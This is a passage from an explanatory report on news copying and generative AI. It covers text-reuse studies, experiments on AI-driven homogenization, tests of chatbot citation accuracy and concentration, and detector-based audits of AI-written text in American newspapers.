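*Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (Šķestere, 2025) examined Latvian coverage of a single reform, the merging of local authorities, from January 2019 to July 2020. The country's only agency, LETA, prompted 47% of the online articles, and 37% of the websites' content matched the agency's almost word for word. Šķestere compared pairs of texts by scoring the words they shared and counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. A hand check of 60 pairs showed that texts scoring above 0.5 on the first measure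 dealt with the same event, while those above 0.6 were often partial copies. These scores are based on shared words, so they cannot be compared with the embedding scores given earlier for articles on the same topic.

The Latvian figures may be lower for other kinds of news, because an 18-month government reform, with its ministry presentations and parliamentary votes, is ideal material for an agency. Still, they resemble results from elsewhere. Šķestere cites, among others, *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) for the finding that nearly half of Dutch news content drew on the national agency, ANP.

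Despite this copying, *Telling a Different Story* found that the diversity of newspaper coverage rose modestly over nearly two decades in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. The study compared pairs of articles published on the same day in the same country. Boczkowski and de Santos had found that print newspapers in Buenos Aires became more alike, but they looked at which stories the papers chose and covered only a handful of titles. The European result is a reason not to assume that news was becoming uniform before AI arrived.

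Variety also depends on where people read the news. In *News Diversity Across Platforms*, Steensen, Kalsnes and colleagues (2026) used software that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together. They applied it to 224,905 articles that 22 Norwegian outlets published in 2023, and to the same outlets' social media posts. The news sites covered a broad range of topics, while the posts were narrower, with more politics and human-interest stories on Facebook, more entertainment on Instagram and more sensational events on TikTok. *Flattening the news* (2026) uses the same technique to compare national, regional and local outlets in Norway.

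Topic diversity does not measure copying, because two newsrooms can send their own reporters to the same events, and a site that covers a hundred topics can copy every article. The Norwegian results identify another source of similarity, since outlets that choose posts to suit Facebook or TikTok can end up with similar feeds without taking anything from each other. The Norwegian data also come from the first full year after ChatGPT's release, so unlike the French data they may include some AI-written text.

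### What matching identical passages misses

The investigative site Mediapart broke some of France's biggest political scandals, and other outlets named it as a source more than 5,000 times in 2013. Yet its text was not among the most copied. Cagé and colleagues suggest this is because Mediapart's articles are long, so a newsroom that wants the story has to rewrite it. Each rewrite counts as original text in their data, as would the national site's version of the Harwick story. The originality rate measures new wording, so an article can score 100% without any original reporting.

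Other borrowed material also goes undetected. If a French site translated a scoop from a foreign newspaper, its article would count as original because the foreign article is not in the collection. The researchers left out broadcasts too, so they could not detect a website taking a story from the evening television news.

Press releases, like the police statement mentioned above, cause the opposite error, making text matching overstate copying. To address this, the researchers had two assistants classify all 25,215 stories by hand. In 84.5% of them the information was already public, for example because it came from the government, the police, a company or a sports event. Only 7% began with an outlet's own reporting, and 1.3% were investigations like the Courier's. Articles on the public stories tended to be less original. Some of the apparent copying between rivals must therefore come from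 outlets using the same statement, but the averages don't show how much.

Text matching also cannot recognise independent reporting of the same facts. Two reporters who attend a council meeting and describe it in their own words will both correctly score as original, but so will a writer who only paraphrases one of their articles. If the two reporters both quote a long answer from the mayor in full, the one who publishes second will look like a copyist.

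These weaknesses were easier to accept in 2013. Pasting a paragraph took seconds and rewriting it took perhaps twenty minutes, so newsrooms that copied to save time had a reason to leave the wording alone, and identical text was a reasonable sign of such copying. An LLM makes rewriting almost as quick as pasting, and if told to use fresh wording, it will seldom leave 100 characters in a row unchanged, except in quotations. Repeating the French study on today's articles could therefore show less matching text, and so higher measured originality, even if outlets were copying just as much and doing less reporting. Embeddings would catch many of the rewrites, but similar embeddings are weaker evidence of copying than a long shared passage.

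The audience findings are also harder to apply to AI rewrites. In 2013, an article with copied wording usually had copied facts too, so the data cannot show which of the two put readers off. If readers were looking for new information, an LLM's paraphrase should do no better than a verbatim copy. But Cagé and colleagues note that Google uses original content as one signal in ranking news. If some of the extra readers came from search results that favoured new wording, a rewrite could attract those readers without any new reporting.

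## Controlled tests of AI writing and AI search

Text matching can show that articles are alike, but not whether AI made them so. An experiment can test whether AI is the cause, because researchers decide which writers get a chatbot. They then compare how much the work varies among writers with the chatbot and among those without it. Researchers can also run controlled tests of AI search tools, which some journalists use for story research. They choose an article, ask the tool about it and check which outlet it credits.

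### Variety among people who write with AI

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write stories of about eight sentences. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea to start from, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories by writers with access to five ideas about 8% more novel than the unaided ones, and the least creative writers gained the most. But when the researchers compared embeddings of the stories, those written with AI ideas were more like one another than the unaided ones were.

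Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and none could see that the others were getting similar ideas. An editor who reads only one writer's work cannot see the loss of variety either, because it appears only across many writers' work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites later experiments that found a similar loss in collaborative writing and brainstorming.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of other studies into one estimate), had only six results on diversity, from 1,017 participants. It estimated the loss of diversity at 0.86 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*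 (2026), puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations, which the researchers call small.

If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.334 means that a random score from the AI group will be higher than a random score from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect and about 73% with the 2025 estimate. The newer figure of 0.334 deserves more trust because it is based on ten times as many results. It also held up when de Rooij and Biskjaer checked whether journals' preference for positive findings could explain it. They argue, plausibly, that a small effect can still matter when very large numbers of people use similar systems, but an average over separate experiments doesn't measure this.

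Part of the effect may come from how researchers set up the experiments. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) points out that such studies in effect give every participant the same AI collaborator, whereas members of a human team bring different views. Its experiment suggests that giving the AI varied personas can reduce the effect. A newsroom that writes its own detailed instructions for an LLM may therefore keep more of its character than one whose reporters all type the same short request into the same chatbot.

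The same paper cites Moon and colleagues (2025), who compared college admissions essays from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays had a more varied vocabulary, but the ideas within each essay were less varied, and the essays' themes were harder to tell apart. Other things may also have changed in those years. Still, the later essays could have looked more original by a measure of new wording such as the French originality rate.

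### How far this applies to news

News reports have less room to vary than short stories because they have to match the facts. If two reporters covering the Harwick resignation both correctly write that the council paid £340,000, readers lose nothing from the repetition. But reporters can still differ in which angle they take, whom they call and what they look into next. Losing that variety would matter more than having similar sentences.

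De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger effects when people had to come up with ideas on a narrow topic than when the task had few constraints. News writing is a narrow task, so by this evidence AI might reduce variety more in news than in fiction. But articles about the same event are much more alike to begin with than short stories are, so there is less variety to lose.

The experiments also compare AI-assisted work with work that people produced from scratch. In a newsroom, the alternative is often agency copy or a quick rewrite by hand. Replacing ten identical agency reports with ten LLM rewrites could make the news more varied in wording and even in emphasis. In their Danish simulation, Johansen and Baumann found that AI rewriting can increase semantic diversity, meaning how much articles on the same topic differ from one another. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because the LLMs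 in the simulation rewrote existing articles, while the writers in the experiments started from scratch.

In *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?* (2024), Spangher and colleagues compared how LLMs and journalists approach press releases. They collected 250,000 releases and 650,000 news articles about them, and developed software to identify articles that challenged a release or put it in context. These articles tended to take more creative angles and use more sources. The researchers then had LLMs suggest angles and sources for covering the releases. The LLMs' suggestions were closer to the journalists' choices for angles than for sources, and less creative for both.

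The difference between angles and sources makes sense. Suppose Harwick council announces road repairs. An LLM might well suggest asking whether the contracts went out to competitive bidding, since reporters often ask that about public works. It is less likely to suggest calling the retired clerk who processed the paving invoices, because the press release doesn't mention her and perhaps no web page does.

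The comparison was demanding for the LLMs. The journalists' choices came from finished articles, after they had made calls and dropped ideas that led nowhere, while the LLMs had to plan in advance. The researchers had also selected articles that did more than repeat the release. A reporter who would otherwise have reprinted the release could still benefit from an LLM's unremarkable suggestions. The study measured how creative the suggestions were but did not test whether different newsrooms would get the same ones.

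LLMs have improved greatly since 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date. More recently, *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) compared articles by an AI agent called Data2Story with articles by human journalists. The agent did better on coverage, analysis and showing how it had reached its results. The journalists were still better at finding angles from outside the data. For example, the agent could use a table of repairs to report that people manage to fix far more knives than printers, but it couldn't explain why, because that required expert testimony.

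Some of that advantage comes from the test's set-up, because an agent given only a table cannot quote an expert. An agent with web search could find experts' public comments. But if those comments came from another outlet's interview, the agent would be taking that outlet's reporting, and the new article would look better sourced without containing any original reporting.

### Whether AI search finds the original

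Writers who rely on AI search tools need to know whose reporting they are using. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a test of eight such tools, published in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. According to TechRound, the researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. When they put the same excerpts into an ordinary search engine, the right article came up in the top three results.

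*AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the AI tools were wrong more than 60% of the time and rarely indicated uncertainty. According to a list of the findings on beSpacific, the tools also made up links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. Paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than free ones. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee that the company's chatbot would cite the publisher correctly.

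The 60% error rate does not describe everyday research, because reporters seldom paste in a paragraph and ask who wrote it. The comparison with ordinary search also favors the search engine, because the test used only excerpts that the search engine could find. But the test does isolate the ability to trace a text to its publisher, which is what matters for attribution. Many of the tools' answers failed even when the tools had the article's exact words.

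The Tow Center returned to the subject in January 2026 with CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?*, which deals more with breaking news than with citations. It describes a Wired test in which some major AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the United States' capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger test with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Attributions were missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and 20% had major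 accuracy problems.

Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The broadcasters had a stake in the result because the assistants compete with them for audiences, but they also know their own stories well enough to spot a wrong credit that an outsider would miss. The EBU and BBC also reported some improvement since an earlier BBC test. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although AI companies had updated their products by then.

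Later results on accuracy are much better. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, an LLM turned new articles from six regional BBC services into multiple-choice questions about specific details, such as which city would host a round of peace talks. Four chatbots got more than 90% of the 2,100 questions right. In a separate one-day check without answer options, average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points, so the main scores are best read as an upper limit.

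Two of the chatbots answered most questions correctly while rarely or never citing the BBC. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers and got 85% of the questions right, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it and got about 90% right. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers. The BBC tries to keep AI companies from collecting its pages, so a chatbot may never cite it because the company behind it is complying. The chatbot can still give the same facts if another site has published them.

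Suzgun and colleagues conclude that most of the chatbots reached their answers through "secondary or derivative sources", but their data don't fully support this. As with the matching passages in the French study, both outlets may have used the same official statement, or the BBC may have taken a fact from a news agency. The test shows that the chatbots could answer without crediting the outlet behind the question. The researchers did not trace each fact to its origin, which would be necessary to determine who deserved the credit.

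Models that cited sources more often were not always more accurate. GPT-5 gave at least one source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 84.7% and ranked third.

More than 70% of the errors began with the search. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in another 32.7% it had found a source on the right topic with different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English sources that put the share at 10–12% and answered from those. Chatbots most often found nothing useful when the question concerned local details, or people and places with little coverage elsewhere. A story like the Courier's has little coverage elsewhere until larger outlets pick it up, after which a search tool has several other versions to choose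 from.

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) examined how AI models handle Canadian journalism. It found that 52% of the answers linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the researchers asked the models to name the outlet, the naming rate rose to between 74% and 97%. A writer who copies the text of an answer without the links will therefore often remove the only credit to the source.

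### A narrow range of outlets

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, examined which outlets AI tools cite by putting 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Tobitt (2026) describes the method in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*. The LLM Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the queries, which covered politics, celebrities, sport and other subjects. IPPR ran them in October and November 2025 and analysed more than 2,500 links. It counted only links within the text of an answer, because those at the bottom may not have contributed to it.

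Each AI tool linked to one news outlet clearly more often than any other, and that outlet received 34% of the tool's news links on average. ChatGPT linked most often to the Guardian, which received 27% of its news links. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, which is higher than its share of links because most answers have several links. The Telegraph appeared in 4% of ChatGPT's answers, and the BBC in none. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in more than half of their answers.

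Business arrangements explain some of these differences. The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, while the BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. But Gemini also cited the Guardian most often, and Perplexity cited the BBC more than any other outlet despite the block. IPPR worries that a narrow choice of sources will limit the views readers see. According to Tobitt, IPPR also fears that licensing could shut out smaller and local publishers, which are less likely to get deals.

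Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, compared these results with older ways of reaching the news. He used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of how far a few companies dominate a market, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Ten outlets with 10% each score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a single outlet with the whole market scores 10,000. Nielsen mentions 2,000 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The table shows how much the top outlet in each tool adds to that tool's score, using the shares that Tobitt reports.

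| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Share of links to news outlets | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 1,681 |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 1,369 |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 961 |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 729 |

Nielsen measured concentration using the shares of each AI tool's top ten outlets and compared the totals with British figures from 2017. In AI Overviews and Gemini, a single outlet adds more to the total than ten equal outlets would together. The 2017 figures came from *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals* (Nielsen and Fletcher, 2022), which used tracking data on what people did online. In that data, direct visits were concentrated on a few news sites, while visits through search engines, social media and aggregators were spread much more widely. The AI tools' references were more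 concentrated than even the direct visits.

Nielsen acknowledges that the two datasets differ, since one records real people's visits and the other counts references in answers to researchers' queries. They are also more than eight years apart. The sample of 100 queries is small, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of them.

The four tools also link most often to different outlets, so links are less concentrated across all the tools than within each one. If people used the tools equally, the BBC's share of links would average 18%, far below its 41% in AI Overviews. A reporter who always uses the same tool would still get links as concentrated as that tool's.

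*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), however, found that people's website visits were less concentrated after using an LLM than after using a search engine. The data cover websites of every kind, so people may be visiting a wider range of shops and reference sites while still seeing the same few news outlets. Visits also measure something different from citations, because a reader can learn the news from an answer without opening any of its links.

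The concentration of citations matters for the copying of news mainly when a large outlet has followed up a smaller one's story. A link to the Guardian is the right credit for the Guardian's own reporting, but if it followed up a story the Courier broke, a tool that favours the Guardian may send readers there and never mention the Courier. IPPR counted how often tools cited each outlet, not who broke the stories, so its results make this outcome plausible but don't show how often it happens.

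### Using an AI search tool for background

On Tuesday morning, a magazine reporter asks an AI search tool what happened in Harwick. The answer gives the sum as £340,000 and links to the national news site and a radio station. The site rewrote the Courier's article, and the station published an agency report that also drew on the Courier. The reporter appears to have two sources for the figure but has only one, the Courier, which the answer doesn't mention.

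This matters for accuracy as well as credit. Suppose a newsroom gets a sum like this wrong in one story out of 20. If two newsrooms check the audit separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about one story out of 400. If both take the figure from the Courier, both will be wrong whenever the Courier is, or in one story out of 20, so the second link adds no evidence.

Tests support parts of this example. The Tow Center found that tools cited copied and syndicated articles, and a toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists wrong attribution of syndicated material as an error assistants make. But none of the tests described here counted how often two links in one answer led back to the same reporting. The claim that this happens regularly is an inference from the French data, where copying was so common that two articles on the same story could easily have had a common source.

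The tests also examined the tools' answers, not how journalists use them. An experienced reporter may open both links before relying on the figure. That helps if the articles name the Courier, but the French data suggest that such credits are rare. She would do better to ask who obtained the audit, then look for the document itself or the earliest article that quotes it. Given the Canadian results, asking the tool to name the outlet may help her start, but the tool could name the national site instead.

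A reporter who misremembers which organisation produced a figure, and asks a chatbot about it, may get an answer that repeats her mistake. Suzgun and colleagues tested four of the chatbots on questions that contained a false detail. One question asked what share of a set of policies the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave the figure as 53% but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. On such questions, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The researchers used only 100 of these questions per chatbot, all in English, and designed them to mislead, so everyday mistakes may reduce accuracy less.

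## Chat logs and AI detection in published news

Controlled tests measure what AI tools can do, while two other studies examine how journalists have used them. One matches journalists' conversations with a chatbot to the articles they published. The other runs newspaper articles through an AI detector, software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. Researchers can see in chat logs what a journalist gave the LLM, but they have logs from very few newsrooms. They can run a detector on articles from thousands of newspapers, though it analyzes only the finished text.

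### Matching chatbot conversations to articles

*Developing Story* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how two small news outlets used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used WildChat, a public collection of 650,000 conversations with people who had received free access to these models. The researchers were first looking for private information, so they used software to pick out conversations containing at least four types of personal details, which left about 5,000 to read. Among these, they noticed people asking for news articles for two outlets, one in southern California and one covering a small country in the Mediterranean region. They then searched the whole collection for place names connected with the outlets.

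Finally, they searched the outlets' websites for articles that closely resembled the chatbot's text and found 111, which they matched to 148 prompts. These matches are firmer evidence than a detector can give, because the log contains the LLM's draft and its date. The Californian outlet published 48 of its 79 matched articles one day after the chat, and the Mediterranean outlet published 19 of its 32 on the day of the chat.

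Of the 148 prompts, 123 asked for a whole article, 19 for a headline and six for edits. In a 2024 survey, most British journalists said they had never used AI for a first draft. The two results are compatible because a search for chatbot text that matches published articles will mostly find people who use chatbots to write articles.

### What the journalists gave the chatbot

The prompts contained 182 pieces of source material, which Brigham and colleagues sorted by type.

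| Material | Californian outlet | Mediterranean outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and unidentified text | 39 | 9 |
| Press releases | 30 | 4 |
| Other outlets' news articles | 18 | 15 |
| Interviews | 14 | 2 |
| Official reports, event listings, organisations' websites and social media posts | 35 | 2 |
| The outlet's own articles | 1 | 8 |
| Emails | 0 | 5 |

Other outlets' articles made up 33 of the 182 pieces, or 18%. The share was 13% at the Californian outlet and 33% at the Mediterranean one. Users at the Mediterranean outlet supplied only other outlets' articles in 13 of the 34 prompts that asked for an article. Unless they added something before publication, the resulting articles contained no original reporting.

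One of these users asked the model for a new article based on another outlet's and told it, "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them". The prompt also asked it to credit the other outlet for "very sensitive information". This resembles the practice of the Canadian newsrooms that often credit a competitor only for stories they cannot verify. Such credit mainly protects the newsroom that copies, because it shifts responsibility for a risky claim to the other outlet.

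The 18% is a lower bound for these prompts because the researchers counted a text as another outlet's article only if they found the same wording online. Any article that a journalist had translated or paraphrased first went into the category of drafts and unidentified text, which has 48 pieces. If all 48 came from other outlets, the share would be about 45%. However, the count doesn't separate rivals' articles from agency copy that an outlet may have paid to use.

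The 18% figure comes from two outlets that happened to appear in one dataset, so it does not describe journalism in general. A few busy users could account for most of the prompts, and a newsroom with its own paid AI tools would have had little reason to use a free chatbot that published its conversations. The figure is also a share of the material supplied, so it does not show how many articles or journalists relied on other outlets.

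Brigham and colleagues used ROUGE-L to measure how much the journalists changed the drafts. Here, ROUGE-L is the share of the draft's words that reappear in the same order in the published article. The median was 0.62. One article that the Mediterranean outlet based on another outlet's story scored 0.71.

These scores suggest light editing, but they don't capture some kinds of work. A journalist who published a whole draft and added ten paragraphs of original reporting would score 1, as would one who checked every fact, found no mistakes and changed nothing. Deleting half the draft would lower the score to about 0.5, even if the journalist rewrote none of the remaining sentences.

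The logs probably captured only part of the two outlets' AI use. Brigham and colleagues ran the AI detector GPTZero on a random sample of 585 articles from each outlet, published between January 2020 and April 2024. The number with high AI scores rose noticeably after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Some of the chats also exposed journalists' sources. One prompt contained a full WhatsApp conversation that included a source's phone number and details of their children's health. Brigham and colleagues alerted the creators of WildChat, who removed the conversations from the public dataset. The removal protects the source, but other researchers can no longer use the public version to check how the team classified the material.

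### AI-written text in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that used the commercial detector Pangram. About twice a week between 15 June and 15 September 2025, the researchers downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each newspaper with a working RSS feed, a list of new articles that software can read. They collected 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers. Pangram divides a text into segments, scores each one, then labels the whole text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

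It flagged 9.1% of the articles, labelling 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. A mixed article could be a reporter's own story with a few paragraphs polished by AI, or an AI draft with an introduction written by the reporter. Russell and colleagues stress that the labels do not prove how anyone wrote a particular article.

The rate varied widely. The table gives the share of articles flagged, except for topics, where it gives the average AI-likelihood score.

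| Comparison | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Print circulation | Below 100,000: 9.3% | Above 100,000: 1.7% |
| Topic | Weather: 27.7% | Conflict and war: 4.3% |
| Owner | Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media: over 15% each | Hearst and Nash Holdings: under 1% each |
| Language | Other than English: 31.0% | English: 8.0% |

The difference between small and large newspapers in the share of articles flagged by Pangram comes mainly from a minority of small papers. The average share was 8.5% at the smaller papers, but their median was only 2.9%, not much higher than the 1.8% median for the 24 largest papers. The researchers had circulation figures for only about half of the newspapers, and most of those figures dated from 2019.

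A newspaper's owner may affect its use of AI more than its size does. Pangram flagged 81% of the weather articles at Advance Publications and 68% of the science and technology articles at Boone. Weather had the highest share of flagged articles of any topic, but forecasts usually start from public data, so they contain little original reporting to copy. In crime and justice, where local papers often have exclusive stories, the share was 5.2%.

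Most of the flagged non-English articles were in Spanish. To test whether machine translation might explain the high rate of 31%, Russell and colleagues had an LLM translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and tested them again. Translation usually lowered the AI score. After translation into Spanish, 32 articles were no longer flagged and only four were newly flagged. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the high rate, although newspapers may use translation tools that the researchers did not test.

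### How reliable the detector is

Russell and colleagues include employees of Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. The company benefits if people think undisclosed AI writing is common, so independent tests are important.

The main concern is false positives, meaning human-written texts that the detector flags as AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflict of interest, found a false positive rate of 0.08% for Pangram on news. At that rate, if people had written all 186,507 newspaper articles, Pangram would flag about 149 of them (186,507 × 0.0008). It flagged 17,059, so at most about one flag in 114 would be false.

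The result depends on the false positive rate, and other tests give different rates. Pangram's own *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports 0.001% for news. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. The highest figure, 1.844%, comes from Graphite's *Five Percent*, which tested 15,700 web articles dated between January 2020 and November 2022.

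| Source of the rate | False positive rate | False flags if people wrote all 186,507 articles | Share of the 17,059 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, news | 0.001% | 2 | 0.01% |
| Jabarian and Imas, news | 0.08% | 149 | 0.9% |
| Russell and colleagues, older opinion pieces | 0.10% | 187 | 1.1% |
| Graphite, older web articles | 1.844% | 3,439 | 20.2% |

The 0.08% is less precise than it looks because Jabarian and Imas tested only 300 human-written news articles, and a single mistake among 300 would be 0.33%. The lower figure presumably averages several runs on the same articles, one for each AI model in the comparison. Even with no mistakes on 300 articles, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%. Jabarian and Imas also chose the cut-off score for news that worked best on those same articles, whereas Russell and colleagues used Pangram's standard labels.

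Graphite's figure may be too high for newspapers. It covers web articles of all kinds, with text taken from a 2026 crawl, and some website owners may have revised old articles with AI while keeping the original date. Russell and colleagues found a newspaper reporter who appeared to have done something similar by republishing earlier stories in AI-assisted versions. Even at Graphite's rate, about 80% of the flags would be correct.

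The opinion pieces are a better test for this study because the researchers gave them the same labels as the news articles. To check whether Pangram might mistake certain reporters' styles for AI writing, the researchers also collected about 20,000 articles by ten reporters who each had at least three flagged stories in 2025. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles published before ChatGPT's release, 15.7% of those from 2023 and 40.4% of those from 2025. The researchers chose these reporters for their flagged stories, so the ten are not typical, but their ordinary writing style cannot easily explain the rise.

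Detectors also miss some AI text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026. Pangram flagged none of 495 human-written passages and caught all 297 that AI had written from a short prompt, but it missed 10% of the passages in which the AI imitated an author's style after reading five samples of their work. The test covered blogs, fiction and scientific writing but not news, though a newsroom that has an LLM rewrite articles in its house style is asking for a similar kind of imitation.

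Missed AI text lowers the estimate and false flags raise it, but a formula can correct for both. Suppose a share *p* of all articles contains AI text, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. It then flags *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all articles. Solving for *p* gives (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). The flagged share was 9.15% before rounding. With a false positive rate of 0.08% and a detector that catches 90% of AI text, the corrected share is 10.1%. With Graphite's false positive rate and a detector that catches all AI text, it is 7.4%.

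Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate correction to the whole web, with error rates that varied by language, length and type of site. They estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links and 11.6% on the most widely linked ones, a gap similar to the one between small and large newspapers.

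### Audits with other detectors and newer data

Russell and colleagues found that GPTZero gave the same label as Pangram to 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written, but to only 392 of 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. The two detectors may differ partly because they treat mixed texts differently, but their disagreement leaves more doubt about individual articles than the low false positive rates suggest.

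In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separately audited about 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 without using Pangram. The articles included opinion pieces from American, British and Canadian outlets and local American news. The researchers first tested several detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from before GPT models existed and kept three, which were right at least 97% of the time. They counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of the three detectors did.

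After ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-generated opinion pieces rose tenfold at local outlets and much less at major ones. This supports the pattern Russell and colleagues found, although a tenfold rise from a very low base can still be small. The detectors also flagged weather forecasts and subscription notices that seemed to come from fixed templates. Newsrooms used such templates long before LLMs, so some of the weather stories flagged in the larger study could also have come from templates.

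Russell and colleagues have since added articles published up to 12 June 2026 and rescored everything with a newer version of Pangram, according to *Updates* (2026) on the study's website, AI News Audit. The website has no connection with the Canadian audit of the same name. The update gives no new overall percentage, so the 9.1% figure still applies only to summer 2025.

AI use has probably grown since then, at least on opinion pages. Between June and September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) covers 310 guest columns that the same newspapers published over about a month in summer 2026. Pangram labelled ten of them at least 80% AI and another 40 partly AI, 16% in total. The comparison exaggerates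 the growth, because the 2025 figure includes staff columnists, who use AI much less than guests do.

### Disclosure and factual errors

Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any statement that AI had helped to write them. Seven of the articles (3.5%) had one. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers, and two of the other 14 banned AI-written content altogether.

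The abstract of the 2026 conference version by Russell and colleagues still gives an earlier count of five disclosures in 100 articles. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* reports that the disclosures in that first sample appeared only in environmental reporting, such as weather forecasts and air-quality alerts.

Taking one article from each newspaper gives a newspaper with one flagged article as much weight as one with hundreds. The result is therefore a better guide to how many newspapers disclose AI use than to how many AI-written articles carry a notice. Some flagged articles may also not need a notice under the newsroom's own rules, for example if AI only corrected the grammar. Disclosing AI use is also different from crediting the original source. If the national site's article on Harwick carried a note that AI helped to write it, readers still would not learn from the note that the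 Courier had found the audit.

The researchers also checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written against outside sources. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of those labelled human-written. One article said that 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure was 19%. Another gave the wrong expiry date for a government programme, and a third misstated how often its own newspaper appeared in print.

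In a fourth article, most of the quotations did not match the transcript of the public meeting they supposedly came from. Many resembled what people had said but used different words. This is a particular risk when an LLM rewrites a story, because an instruction to use fresh wording can lead it to change the quotations too. If a writer at the national site asked an LLM to rewrite the Courier's article, the new version could quote the mayor as saying something he never said.

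The ratio of 8.2 is uncertain because it depends on only five articles with errors among those labelled as human-written. By a standard calculation, the true ratio could be from about 3 to 20. Russell and colleagues say little about how the reviewers worked. If the reviewers knew which articles Pangram had labelled as AI, they may have looked harder for mistakes in those. The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused all the extra errors. Newspapers that rely on AI may have fewer editors, and an understaffed paper is likely to publish more mistakes however it writes its stories.

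### Whose reporting the AI used

A detector can indicate that AI wrote an article, but not where the facts came from. Suppose the Courier's reporter had asked an LLM to write up her notes on the audit. Pangram would probably flag her article, although it contains three weeks of original reporting. It would probably also flag an LLM's rewrite of that article on the national site, but a rewrite done by hand would pass as human-written.

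Russell and colleagues come closest to filling this gap with an analysis that used cosine similarity to find articles that closely resembled one another. Pangram flagged only 3.1% of the nearly identical articles (scores of 0.95 or more), many of which were Associated Press reports that several newspapers had reprinted. It flagged 14.3% of articles with scores between 0.85 and 0.95, well above the overall rate.

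This result would be expected if newspapers were using AI to reword agency copy or each other's stories. GPT-4o's rewrites in the Danish simulation also fell within this range on average, although scores from different embedding models are not strictly comparable. But AI-written weather alerts for neighbouring towns were common in the data, and these would resemble one another without any copying. The analysis cannot separate the two explanations because it does not establish which article in a group came first.

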